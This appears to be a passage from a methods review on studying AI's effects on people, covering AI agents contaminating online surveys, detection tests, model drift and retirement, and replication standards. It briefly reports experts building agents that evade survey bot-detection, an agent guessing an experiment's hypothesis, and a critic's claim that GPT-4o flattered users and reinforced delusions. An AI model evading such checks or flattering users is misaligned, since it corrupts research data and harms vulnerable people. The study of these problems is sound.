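In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning to experiments that measure how people perform tasks. They suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because the response times looked unusual. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar offline task, and concluded that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel's team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but kept their main warning and posted videos of bots completing three typical tasks.

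Westwood and Frederick had meanwhile answered the February letter with a field audit of one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. They argued that contamination was "real and substantial", and projected that a 4.4% rate of AI help would inflate a treatment effect by 2.3 percentage points.

Rothschild and colleagues objected that this research had shown what agents can do but not that they were contaminating real studies. Westwood had not released the agent's code, and Westwood and Frederick had not published their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. Their rate may also have been too high, because there was no sign that they had first applied the usual quality checks. Tracking typing and pasting mostly detects people who use chatbots, so even a correct rate would be weak evidence about agents with their own accounts.

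This reply has five authors, one of whom works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. These ties are a good reason to want evidence from somebody else. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper and the two letters, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors then posted it unchanged. Journals turn down replies for many reasons, so the rejection doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

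In the first large measurement, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They found agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The MTurk agents answered so badly that they looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots. The study was not independent, however, because Prolific paid for it, and outsiders can't examine the detector, which Prolific built. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined to take part and raised both objections. In a pilot, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people, but it might not recognise other systems.

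Independent evidence came in October from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to measure how often humans fail them, then kept the five that worked best. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific, about 11% on CloudResearch's own panel and 41% on MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Some who failed were probably humans who pasted text, so these rates don't measure the share of participants who were AI agents.

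Zhang and colleagues also challenged experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents built without seeing the survey. One expert who knew every test built an agent that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. This makes large-scale fraud for profit unlikely for now, though costs may fall and someone who wants to distort a poll doesn't need to make a profit.

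So far, the evidence mostly supports Rothschild's side about agents on Prolific and similar panels, but it doesn't support using MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in the quality of human participants between platforms mattered several times more than agents or chatbot help. In an earlier study, Litman's team asked problem respondents on MTurk to name pictured objects such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in Indian English. They gave the Indian names 96% of the time, which suggests they were people in India rather than bots.

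### How contamination shrinks an effect

Suppose a conversation with a chatbot lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 10 points, but 20% of the respondents in each group are agents whose answers don't depend on the conversation. The average effect is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. If a share *c* of respondents is unaffected, an effect *E* appears as (1 − *c*)*E*. In one simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrank to 0.36 when 10% of people used AI, which fits this formula exactly. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a 20% smaller effect requires about 56% more people for the same chance of detecting it.

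When people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. In the medical quiz, people get 11 answers right without help, and using a chatbot adds 2. If 95% of the chatbot group use it, they average 11 + 0.95 × 2 = 12.9. If 30% of the control group also use one, they average 11 + 0.30 × 2 = 11.6. The measured difference is then 1.3 answers, which is 65% (0.95 − 0.30) of the true effect of using a chatbot.

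Secret chatbot use in the control group may be part of why crowdworkers seem to gain less from AI than other participants. It probably can't explain the whole drop in the second run of the quiz, where the control group averaged 12.2. 60% of the group would have had to use a chatbot for secret use alone to raise the average from 11 to 12.2.

Researchers who know the rate of chatbot use in each group can divide the measured difference in scores by the difference in use. Here, 1.3 / 0.65 recovers the effect of 2 answers. This assumes that assignment to the chatbot group affects scores only by changing who uses a chatbot. The result applies only to people whose use depended on their group, not to those who would have used a chatbot anyway. The calculation also requires participants to report their use honestly. If only 10% of the control group admit to using a chatbot, the researchers will divide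 by 0.85 and get about 1.5 answers. In Veselovsky's experiment, 31 people left clear traces of AI use, but only 11 of them admitted it.

### How contamination creates a false effect

Contamination can also create a false effect if AI answers differently in the two groups. An agent might guess what result the researcher expects and answer accordingly. Westwood gave the agent a well-known experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike if the target is a democracy. It guessed the purpose in 85% of trials of one version and 96% of the other. Suppose 5% of respondents are agents that guess correctly and shift their answers by 40 points. An experiment with no real effect would then show an effect of 2 points (0.05 × 40), and a larger sample would make this false result more statistically significant.

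By the same arithmetic, Westwood and Frederick's projection is a strong claim. If AI use was equally common in both groups, 4.4% of respondents could add 2.3 points to the measured effect only if the effect among them was about 52 points larger than among everybody else (2.3 / 0.044). That could happen on a question where a chatbot gives nearly the same answer every time, but it would be unusual.

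False effects can also arise when one group uses AI more than the other. Suppose longer instructions don't help people write better but lead 30% of them to use a chatbot, compared with 10% of people given short instructions. If chatbot text scores 20 points higher, the longer instructions will seem to improve writing by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

Removing suspected AI users can itself introduce bias. If only the treatment group has to write text, software that looks for pasted text will catch people only in that group. Removing them makes the two groups different, as the exclusion rule did in the first fraction experiment. Screening everyone before random assignment is safer.

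### What each remedy catches and costs

| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Agents with invented identities, people with several accounts | Verified members who use a chatbot or agent, bought accounts | Privacy, and some real people turned away |
| Supervised sessions | Agents and most chatbot use | Help that stays off camera | Staff time |
| Probability samples | Agents and fraudsters who sign themselves up | Invited people who use a chatbot | Money and time |
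| Recorded typing | Pasted text and unnatural typing | Help with multiple-choice questions, retyped text | Privacy and false alarms |
| A second sample from another source | Results that depend on one platform | Problems that both sources share | Another round of data collection |

Identity checks matter most when a survey doesn't recruit from a panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that its organisers shared through social media and professional groups in 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected AI had written most of the responses.

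Stricter checks on an established panel can make results less accurate. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing false respondents from a poll of 11,114 people. Matching respondents to a list of registered voters reduced accuracy because it removed genuine people. A check at sign-up also doesn't show who uses the account later, and Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk accounts.

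According to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), supervised sessions, in which a researcher watches by video or in person, offer the strongest verification. But in *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) describe participants who used AI to deceive them in live interviews about mental health chatbots. Supervised sessions are expensive, because a study of 1,000 people needs 1,000 appointments unless it tests people in groups. People may also try harder, or be more eager to please, when somebody is watching.

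For a probability sample, researchers invite people chosen at random, for example from a list of addresses. Nobody can volunteer, so an AI agent cannot sign up, and Westwood considers such samples "likely" immune to manipulation by agents. Probability samples also include people who would never join a crowdwork platform, which makes them better for estimating how the public would react. But invited people can use a chatbot to answer questions as easily as crowdworkers can.

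Recorded typing was the best single test in Zhang's study. It flagged every commercial agent that ran on simple instructions and none of the 211 people tested in person. It is less effective at detecting people who use a chatbot for only a question or two. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or short exact answers, which leave little typing to examine.

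Even when detection software has a low error rate, many of the responses it flags can be honest if few respondents use AI. Prolific reports that its check for chatbot-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of honest responses. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses had AI help and the software flags all 100 of them. It will also flag about 59 of the 9,900 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged responses will be honest. In a writing task where a third of people use AI, almost all of the flags would be correct.

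A second sample can show whether a result depends on where the participants came from. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed participants who failed a detection test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Agents may have raised the MTurk average, but humans who use AI and see nothing wrong with it may have raised it too. Researchers still have to find the cause of a difference between samples after a comparison reveals it.

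In an experiment that compares people with and without AI, secret chatbot use in the control group is probably a bigger threat than automated respondents. Researchers can check for it affordably by randomly assigning a small part of the control group to supervised sessions. If the unsupervised people do much better on the same questions, some of them are probably getting help.

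## Models that change or disappear, and archived snapshots

Researchers can lose control of the AI that their participants talk to. A provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name or version label (called model drift), and providers eventually withdraw most models. In 2026, several researchers repeated tests on the same models weeks or months apart and ran into one problem or the other. Their results show that naming the exact version of a model doesn't guarantee that a later team will get the same treatment. The tests didn't include human participants, so they can't show that any effect on people changed.

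### Repeat tests of the same models

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether the user should pull the lever in the trolley problem, which would kill one person and save five. On 5 March 2026, the answer was yes in 30.3% of 1,000 requests. On 14 March, with the same dated version of the model and identical wording, the answer was yes in 14% of 100 requests. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model, because many replies were refusals or evasions. When the prompt described the dilemma in full instead of naming it, the answer was always yes.

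This was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose persuasive effect had barely changed across the three political experiments. Those experiments ended in May 2025, so they can't show whether the effect persisted after whatever changed in March 2026. A filter that affects advice about killing someone also might not affect an argument about housing policy.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that drift can change one measure without changing another. Huang gave moral dilemmas to a fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again in August. The effect of answer order roughly halved, though this estimate is imprecise, while the effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed stayed the same to three decimal places. With reasoning set to low, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August. It also began refusing to answer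 two dilemmas about vets. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration of an existing version, but warns that changes in the surrounding software can cause "minor differences".

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a test on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o found a strong effect in May and an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the researchers' software could also produce exactly zero in every run, which makes the result less convincing as evidence of an update.

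Sarkar (2026) finished testing eight models for *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* on a commercial hosting service on 11 June 2026, and the service withdrew four of them on 15 July. Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study again as specified. This is true on that service, but the models were open, so a team with copies of the weights could probably still run them elsewhere.

### What can change behind a version label

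The weights are only one part of a served model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list parts that a provider can alter without announcing it. The right-hand column gives examples of what a participant might notice:

| Part | Possible change | What a participant might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | New hidden instructions about tone or length | Shorter or friendlier replies |
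| Safety filters | A different set of blocked topics | A refusal halfway through a conversation |
| Reasoning settings | Less computation before each answer | Faster but less careful replies |
| Routing | A different model for some requests | Quality that varies between messages |
| Serving software | Weights stored with fewer digits to save money | Slightly different wording or more mistakes |

Researchers who use a model through its API, the interface for programmers, can usually write their own system prompt, but other software may add to it. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line program, in its default configuration, added 17,766 characters of instructions about software engineering before a moral dilemma, along with descriptions of 30 tools.

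Providers design some model labels to point to different models over time. DeepSeek, for example, kept the label "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls it product drift when a provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, and version drift when the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. A dated snapshot guards against an unannounced replacement if the provider keeps its word, but it doesn't prevent version drift.

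Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered versioned labels, but only five documented a label that stays tied to one snapshot. None gave outsiders a way to check that the system answering a request was the one the company had evaluated. Seven of the companies also had a consumer chat app, and none of them disclosed which snapshot the app used. A team that sends participants to an ordinary chatbot website therefore can't say exactly what treatment those participants received.

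### When the model changes during a study

Suppose a persuasion experiment runs for ten weeks and the provider changes a filter after six. The chatbot shifts participants' views by 10 points before the change and 4 points after it. If the team recruits at a steady rate, it will report an effect of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points, which is not the effect of either version.

If a model changes during a study, the comparison with the control group is still fair as long as the team recruited both groups throughout, rather than one after the other. A team that tests a friendly prompt in March and a formal one in April could mistake the effect of a filter added in between for the effect of friendliness.

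Splitting the data at the point where the model changed helps only if someone knows when that happened. Even then, with equal numbers of participants before and after the change, a study needs about four times as many people to detect a change in the effect as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

If the new filter blocks some conversations and the team drops the affected participants, only the chatbot group loses people. This can make the groups differ, as the exclusion rule did in the first fraction experiment. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report how often the chatbot refused.

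### A trial whose model is gone

The 2024 conspiracy experiments used GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's retirement notice, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last snapshot of that model. By November, OpenAI no longer included it among the models still awaiting shutdown. Here is what another team could repeat today:

| Part of the experiment | Can a new team repeat it? |
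|---|---|
| Recruitment, random assignment and rating scale | Yes, though participants now have more experience of chatbots |
| Instructions to the chatbot | Yes, but another model may follow them differently |
| The sentence summarising each person's theory | Only with another model |
| The argument about the theory | Only with another model |
| The unrelated control conversation | Only with another model |
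| The statistical analysis | Yes, from the published data once the errors are corrected |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summary sentence that each participant rated, so replacing the model also changes the outcome measure. A newer model might phrase a theory more cautiously, and people might then agree with it more strongly or be less willing to give it up. A team comparing several models should have one model write the summaries for every group.

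The later experiment with GPT-5.2 found a similar effect, so the general finding doesn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo. But the later experiment can't show how today's participants would respond to GPT-4 Turbo. If it had found no effect, nobody could have tested whether the change of model was the reason.

Other studies in this field used models that OpenAI has since shut down or plans to shut down. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5 on 14 April 2025, while the persuasion researchers were still collecting data with it, and shut it down that July. Liu's fraction experiments used GPT-5, whose original snapshot is due to close on 11 December 2026. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the GPT-4o shutdown, although it says it gives at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

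Researchers probably can no longer repeat the comparison of two GPT-4o versions that gave the clearest evidence that an update can change a model's effect on people. The newer version dates from March 2025, and the only GPT-4o snapshots from that month on OpenAI's retirement lists are specialised ones, for tasks such as web search and speech. The newer version was therefore probably available only as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that pointed to different versions over time and that OpenAI removed in February 2026.

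### Ways to preserve a model or a record of it

| Remedy | What a later team can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated API version | Use the same version while the provider offers it | The provider can change the software around it or withdraw it |
| Open weights | Run the model for as long as a copy exists | Large models need expensive hardware |
| Weights kept by the developer | Ask the developer for access | The developer can refuse |
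| Stored transcripts | Re-analyse the messages or show them to new people | Nobody can continue the conversation |
| Routine test questions | Check whether the model has drifted | They can't restore the earlier behavior |

Open weights are the best option for replication because no company can alter or withdraw a copy the researchers hold. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) advises teams to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if possible, to store a copy. They should also record the hardware and software, since both can affect the output.

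A team studying a commercial chatbot can add a group that uses an open model, which a later team could still run after the commercial one is gone. The open model may affect participants about as strongly. In the political experiments, the open model Llama 3.1 405B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A model is sometimes still available from another host after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. The second host may use different filters, so participants may not be using the same system. One host, Replicate, gives each model version a code calculated from its contents. A researcher who records the code can later check that the files are identical. None of the nine developers made this check possible.

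Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It lists restrictions on research among the drawbacks of retiring models, but it doesn't promise researchers access to the stored weights. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat app, and to API users on request. Anthropic intends to approve these requests "liberally" but does not commit to providing similar access to other retired models.

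OpenAI's retirement policy contains no promise to preserve weights or give researchers access. It says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by contacting the sales team. This might help a well-funded laboratory, but probably not a graduate student trying to repeat a survey experiment.

Transcripts cost almost nothing to store. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so researchers could still check most of the analyses after the models disappeared. Researchers can also show saved messages to new participants. This works well when the AI's part is fixed in advance, as in the film quiz, where recorded wrong answers had much the same effect as live ones. It works less well for a debate, because the chatbot's second message answered what the original participant had just written, so a new participant could only read the exchange. Participants may reveal private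 matters to a chatbot, so researchers need their consent before sharing the conversations.

Sending a model the same test questions before, during and after data collection can help researchers notice drift while there is still time to respond. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tried to find the smallest change such a test can detect. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from an unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance, then trained models on known proportions of harmful medical advice to see how far the scores moved. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. However, Kaplan used two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, so the test may be less sensitive to a commercial provider's updates.

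A quick daily check is much less precise. If 30% of a model's answers to a question are yes, a sample of 100 requests has a margin of error of about 9 points. Results from two days would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The choice of questions also matters. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score covering seven tendencies did not change even though some of the individual scores did. A persuasion team would therefore do better to send typical opening messages from its pilot study and track the length of the replies, the number of factual claims and the refusals. It should also use the same reasoning setting that participants get, because one of Kaplan's models, trained on data that was three-quarters harmful, gave apparently normal answers until Kaplan switched its reasoning off.

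Himmelreich recommends saving the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the server configuration. Himmelreich had not recorded it, so the cause of the March change remains unknown.

### Should a replication use the old model or a current one?

The argument for replicating with the old model is that no other test can show whether the original finding was sound. If a replication with a new model finds nothing, defenders of the original finding can always blame the change of model. A false positive could then stay in the literature indefinitely because nobody can rerun the experiment that produced it. Michaelov and colleagues accept that one closed model can be enough to prove that something is possible, but that doesn't help readers who doubt the original result.

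The argument for replicating a study with a current model is that people no longer use the old one. A school deciding whether to allow chatbots this year learns little from an experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, however well it replicates. Most readers also treat these findings as claims about AI in general, and such claims should hold when the model changes.

Each argument is right about a different question. If a team can run only one test, the choice depends on whether the original claim was about one version or about chatbots in general. To explain why a result has changed, a team needs both tests.

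The best design recruits new people and randomly assigns each of them to the old snapshot, a current model or a control conversation. All three groups take part in the same weeks, with the same topics, instructions and outcome measure. Fixed test questions show whether the old snapshot still behaves as it did in any saved results from the original study. These are the main patterns the team might find:

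| Effect of the old model | Effect of the current model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | Similar | The finding was sound and still applies |
| Close to the original | Much smaller | The finding was sound, but the newer model has less effect |
| Much smaller | Close to the original | A current model has the effect, but the original result is in doubt |
| Much smaller | Much smaller | The original was wrong or inflated, or people have changed |

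The last two patterns leave some doubt about the original study. People who have grown used to chatbots may no longer respond to an old one, even if the first participants did. The same uncertainty affects the politeness experiment. Comparing newcomers with experienced users would help, though people who still avoid chatbots in 2026 probably differ from the newcomers of 2023 in other ways. The provider may also have changed the software around the old weights, which is why the test questions matter.

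The team should compare the two models directly. By the formula given earlier, the study needs 393 people per group, or 1,179 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. If one model had an effect of 0.20 and the other 0.10 in a study of that size, only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the results would not show that only one of the models works.

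Each person could instead talk to both models, on different topics and in random order. This needs fewer people because it compares each person's results with one model to their own results with the other. But the first conversation may affect the second, for example by making people suspicious of the AI's aims.

If the old model is gone but its conversations were saved, a team can still estimate its live effect indirectly. One group talks to a current model live, another reads recorded conversations with the current model, and a third reads recorded conversations with the old one. Each reader gets a conversation about a theory they believe. Suppose the current model moves people by 12 points live and 6 points when recorded, and the old recordings move them by 5. If reading a conversation instead of having one halves the effect of both models, the old model would have moved these people by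 about 10 points live. That assumption could be wrong, since one model's effect may depend more than the other's on responding to each person.

### Objections to keeping old models available

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter replies that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month would take very little computing power. The commenter concedes that it would cost more if the old software were hard to set up again.

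Researchers need only occasional access to an old model. A provider could open each retired model for a few announced weeks a year, and several teams could schedule their replications for those weeks. Someone would still have to maintain the software and handle applications, but this should cost much less than a permanent public service.

Safety is a harder objection to answer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering people and reinforcing their delusions. The critic saw the users' campaign to save it as evidence of how strongly it had shaped their behavior. If the critic is right, a replication could harm some participants, particularly in a study of loneliness or mental health. But researchers also have good reason to check the effects of a model suspected of harming people.

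Publishing the weights of such a model would be risky because the developer could not take them back. Putting a newer safety filter in front of the old model would protect participants, but they would no longer be using the model as it was served in the original study. Supervised access for approved studies seems the better compromise. Researchers could screen out vulnerable people, watch the conversations as they happen and stop any that turn harmful, without changing the model.

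## Shared protocols for trials of AI's effects

Even if an old model is still available, a second team can repeat a study only if it knows what the first team did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Gipiškis and colleagues, proposes a shared set of five principles and 33 guidelines for such trials. Medicine has had similar checklists since 2020, but most medical trials of generative AI still don't fully report which version they used.

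### What people who run these trials report

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how access to AI changes human performance. The 16 trials they discussed covered subjects such as biology, cybersecurity and medicine, and had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the trials, for security or commercial reasons.

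While designing a cybersecurity trial, one interviewee noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed. The team could no longer get the earlier snapshot. Another expected more cheating than in drug trials, because people in a control group can open a chatbot more easily than they can get an experimental drug. A third complained that AI companies, in their reports on new models, often don't state whether participants had a day or a week for a task. A fourth pointed out that when reviewers ask for a test of another model, the team has to recruit new people, whereas it could rerun an automated test.

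These interviews show that the problems occur, but not how often. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, found many of them through other interviewees, and spoke to only one who worked at an AI company. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), another interview study, quotes an expert who called existing trials "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled", but that is one person's opinion.

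### The principles and the guidelines

Four of the five principles come from a 2002 textbook on experiments, and the fifth comes from guidelines on open science. The examples in the right-hand column are from cases described earlier:

| Principle | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure what the researchers say it does? | A trust questionnaire that barely tracks whether people accept wrong advice |
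| Internal validity | Did the AI cause the difference? | An exclusion rule that removes weak participants from only one group |
| External validity | Which other people, tasks and AI systems does the result apply to? | A result from wrong answers about films, reported as a result about AI advice |
| Statistical conclusion validity | How large is the effect, and how certain? | A politeness experiment with ten people per group |
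| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others see what the team did, check it and repeat it? | A paper that names its model only as "GPT-4" |

A study can't make up for failing one principle by doing well on another. For example, a carefully randomized trial with a poor outcome measure reliably estimates an effect on the wrong outcome.

Several of the recommendations bear directly on replication. One is to pin the model version, which means using a single fixed version throughout the study. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend this when they discuss internal validity, but none of their 33 numbered guidelines is devoted to it, so a team working only from that list could miss it.

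Another guideline is that researchers should check whether people used the AI they were offered, for example with activity logs or screen recordings. They should define compliance in advance, for example as using the AI on more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should compare everyone by assigned group, including people who never opened the chatbot and control participants who secretly used one. A second analysis can estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment, as in the earlier calculation for secret chatbot use.

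To stop the control group from using AI, Paskov's interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two groups. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to cheating without penalty. Some interviewees would exclude those who cheated, which conflicts with the rule about keeping everyone in the main analysis. The rule seems better, because excluding them would make the two groups differ, as the exclusion rule did in the first fraction experiment. The admissions are more useful for estimating how much cheating took place.

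Gipiškis and colleagues also want researchers to state exactly what their result covers, and they provide a sentence to fill in. For the medical quiz, it might read: "Among 200 American adults on Prolific answering 20 medical questions, access to this version of the chatbot raised the average score by 2 answers (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) compared with no chatbot, in one session in March 2026. Claims about other people, questions or chatbots need more evidence."

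### A stricter threshold for new claims

For new claims that AI caused an effect, Gipiškis and colleagues would require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Direct replications and very large preregistered studies could use a looser threshold.

The stricter threshold requires about 70% more people for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, according to the Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance*. In the formula given earlier for the number of people per group, 1.96 becomes 2.81, so 15.7/*d*² becomes 26.6/*d*². Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 666 people per group instead of 393. A trial with 110 people in two equal groups would have about a 49% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53, the average in the 420 papers, compared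 with 79% at the usual threshold.

By a rough calculation, METR's first trial (p of about 0.03) and the second fraction experiment (about 0.02) would not meet the new threshold. A stricter threshold protects against chance findings but not against bias, so the first fraction experiment would still pass, with a p-value below 0.001, even though its exclusion rule could explain the whole result.

*Statistical significance*, an article for researchers in medical imaging, calls the lower threshold of 0.005 a palliative at best, because it makes trials more expensive without guaranteeing that they are better. The money could instead pay for a second team to repeat the study at the 0.05 level. If there is no real effect, both studies would find a significant effect in the same direction only about one time in 800, compared with one in 200 for a single study at 0.005. Repeating the study doubles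 the number of participants, whereas the lower threshold requires 70% more, and two studies with 80% power would both detect a real effect only 64% of the time. But a second team might also notice a mistake in the procedure, which would just be repeated with more people if the first study were made larger.

### What the medical checklists require

CONSORT-AI is a list of 14 items for reports of medical trials that test AI, and SPIRIT-AI is a list of 15 for the plans that researchers write beforehand. Both date from 2020 and add to older checklists for trials in general.

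According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which sets out CONSORT-AI, a report should state which version of the AI the trial used, whether earlier supporting studies used the same version, and whether it changed during the trial. It should also describe and explain any changes. According to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which sets out SPIRIT-AI, a trial protocol should state which version the trial will use and how it differs from those in earlier studies.

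These rules suit software that reads scans better than they suit chatbots. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* that CONSORT-AI doesn't require trials to report the system prompt or settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They cite a simulation in which GPT-4o repeatedly diagnosed four emergency cases. With physical examination results included, its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 but 89.4% at a temperature of 1. Two trials could therefore report the same model version and still give their participants different advice.

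Few researchers follow even the existing rules. Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of medical trials of generative AI published up to April 2026. Only 23% fully reported the model version, and 27% gave the system prompt. The scoring was strict, since a report that named the version but didn't mention whether it had changed did not count as full. The nine reports (12%) that cited CONSORT-AI included more of the scored items overall than the others (64% against 47%), but they were not detectably better at reporting the version.

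Few journals have required authors to follow CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting trials of AI. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 trials of mostly older kinds of medical AI and found that 20% stated the version of the AI. Of the 52 journals that published these trials, two required CONSORT-AI by May 2023 and one recommended it, while 28 required CONSORT, the general checklist that it extends.

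The 33 guidelines have even less of a track record. Gipiškis and colleagues say nobody has piloted them or tested whether following them improves research. They compare their guidelines to a set of open-science guidelines that thousands of journals adopted over a decade. They also decided against a shorter version for teams with less money, because the guidelines depend on one another. That is a fair point about quality, but the lack of a shorter version will probably slow adoption.

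### A sample record

Here is what a second team would need in order to repeat the medical quiz. All the details are invented. The entries about the chatbot cover the points that Ko and colleagues consider necessary to identify a generative AI system:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participants | 200 American adults on Prolific, 3 to 14 March 2026, paid $4 for 20 minutes; text of the advertisement |
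| Experience | 62% used a chatbot at least weekly, according to a question asked before random assignment |
| Model | ExampleChat 2, version dated 14 January 2026, with no web search or second model |
| Access | Provider's API, default safety filters |
| Instructions and settings | Full system prompt; temperature 0.7; replies of up to 300 words |
| Earlier attempts | Three system prompts tried on 20 people each; the team kept the one with the fewest refusals |
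| Drift check | The same 100 test questions each morning, with all the answers saved |
| Screens | Screenshots for both groups; the control group's side window showed a page of general instructions |
| Task | All 20 questions in order, the answer key and the time limit |
| Use of AI | 95 of the 100 people in the chatbot group sent a message; 6 control participants admitted using a chatbot |
| Exclusions | 11 people failed an attention check before assignment; none excluded afterwards |
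| Conversations | All 95, with personal details removed and participants' consent to share them |
| Analysis | Preregistered plan, individual scores and code |

If ExampleChat 2 has disappeared by the time of the repeat, the record still lets the second team list exactly what it changed.

### Several laboratories and several tasks

In a stronger form of sharing, several laboratories run the same protocol, each with its own participants. Psychologists have done this in projects such as Many Labs. Suppose eight laboratories each run the medical quiz with 200 people, and the average effect size is 0.5. If the true effect is the same everywhere, nearly all the results should fall between about 0.2 and 0.8. If the results range from −0.3 to 1.2, the effect probably depends on who took part or how each laboratory ran the study.

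If a trial uses a commercial chatbot, the laboratories need to collect their data in the same weeks. Otherwise a change in the model could look like a difference between countries. The laboratories could also compare two models by having each laboratory randomly assign people to one of them.

Some of Paskov's interviewees proposed a shared library of tasks, which would save each team from writing its own and make results easier to compare. But a whole field could end up studying one narrow task. If everyone had adopted the maze task, researchers might now believe that explanations reliably reduce overreliance when the task is hard. A public task may also get into the training data of later models, which would then do better on it than on similar new tasks.

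Laboratories can follow a common protocol for recruitment, random assignment, compliance checks and analysis while varying the tasks and models according to a plan. One team did this in the political persuasion experiments, using the same procedure for 707 issues.

Varying the task also gives a better estimate of the average effect across tasks. Suppose the true effect size varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a project can recruit 1,000 people. If they all do one task, the standard error is about 0.06 for the effect on that task, but √(0.4² + 0.06²), or about 0.40, for the average across tasks. If the project instead uses 20 tasks with 50 people each, the standard error for the average is √(0.4²/20 + 0.06²), or about 0.11. However, 50 people are too few to show much about any single task, and the tasks have to be a reasonable sample of those that people use AI for.

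### Studies as runnable programs

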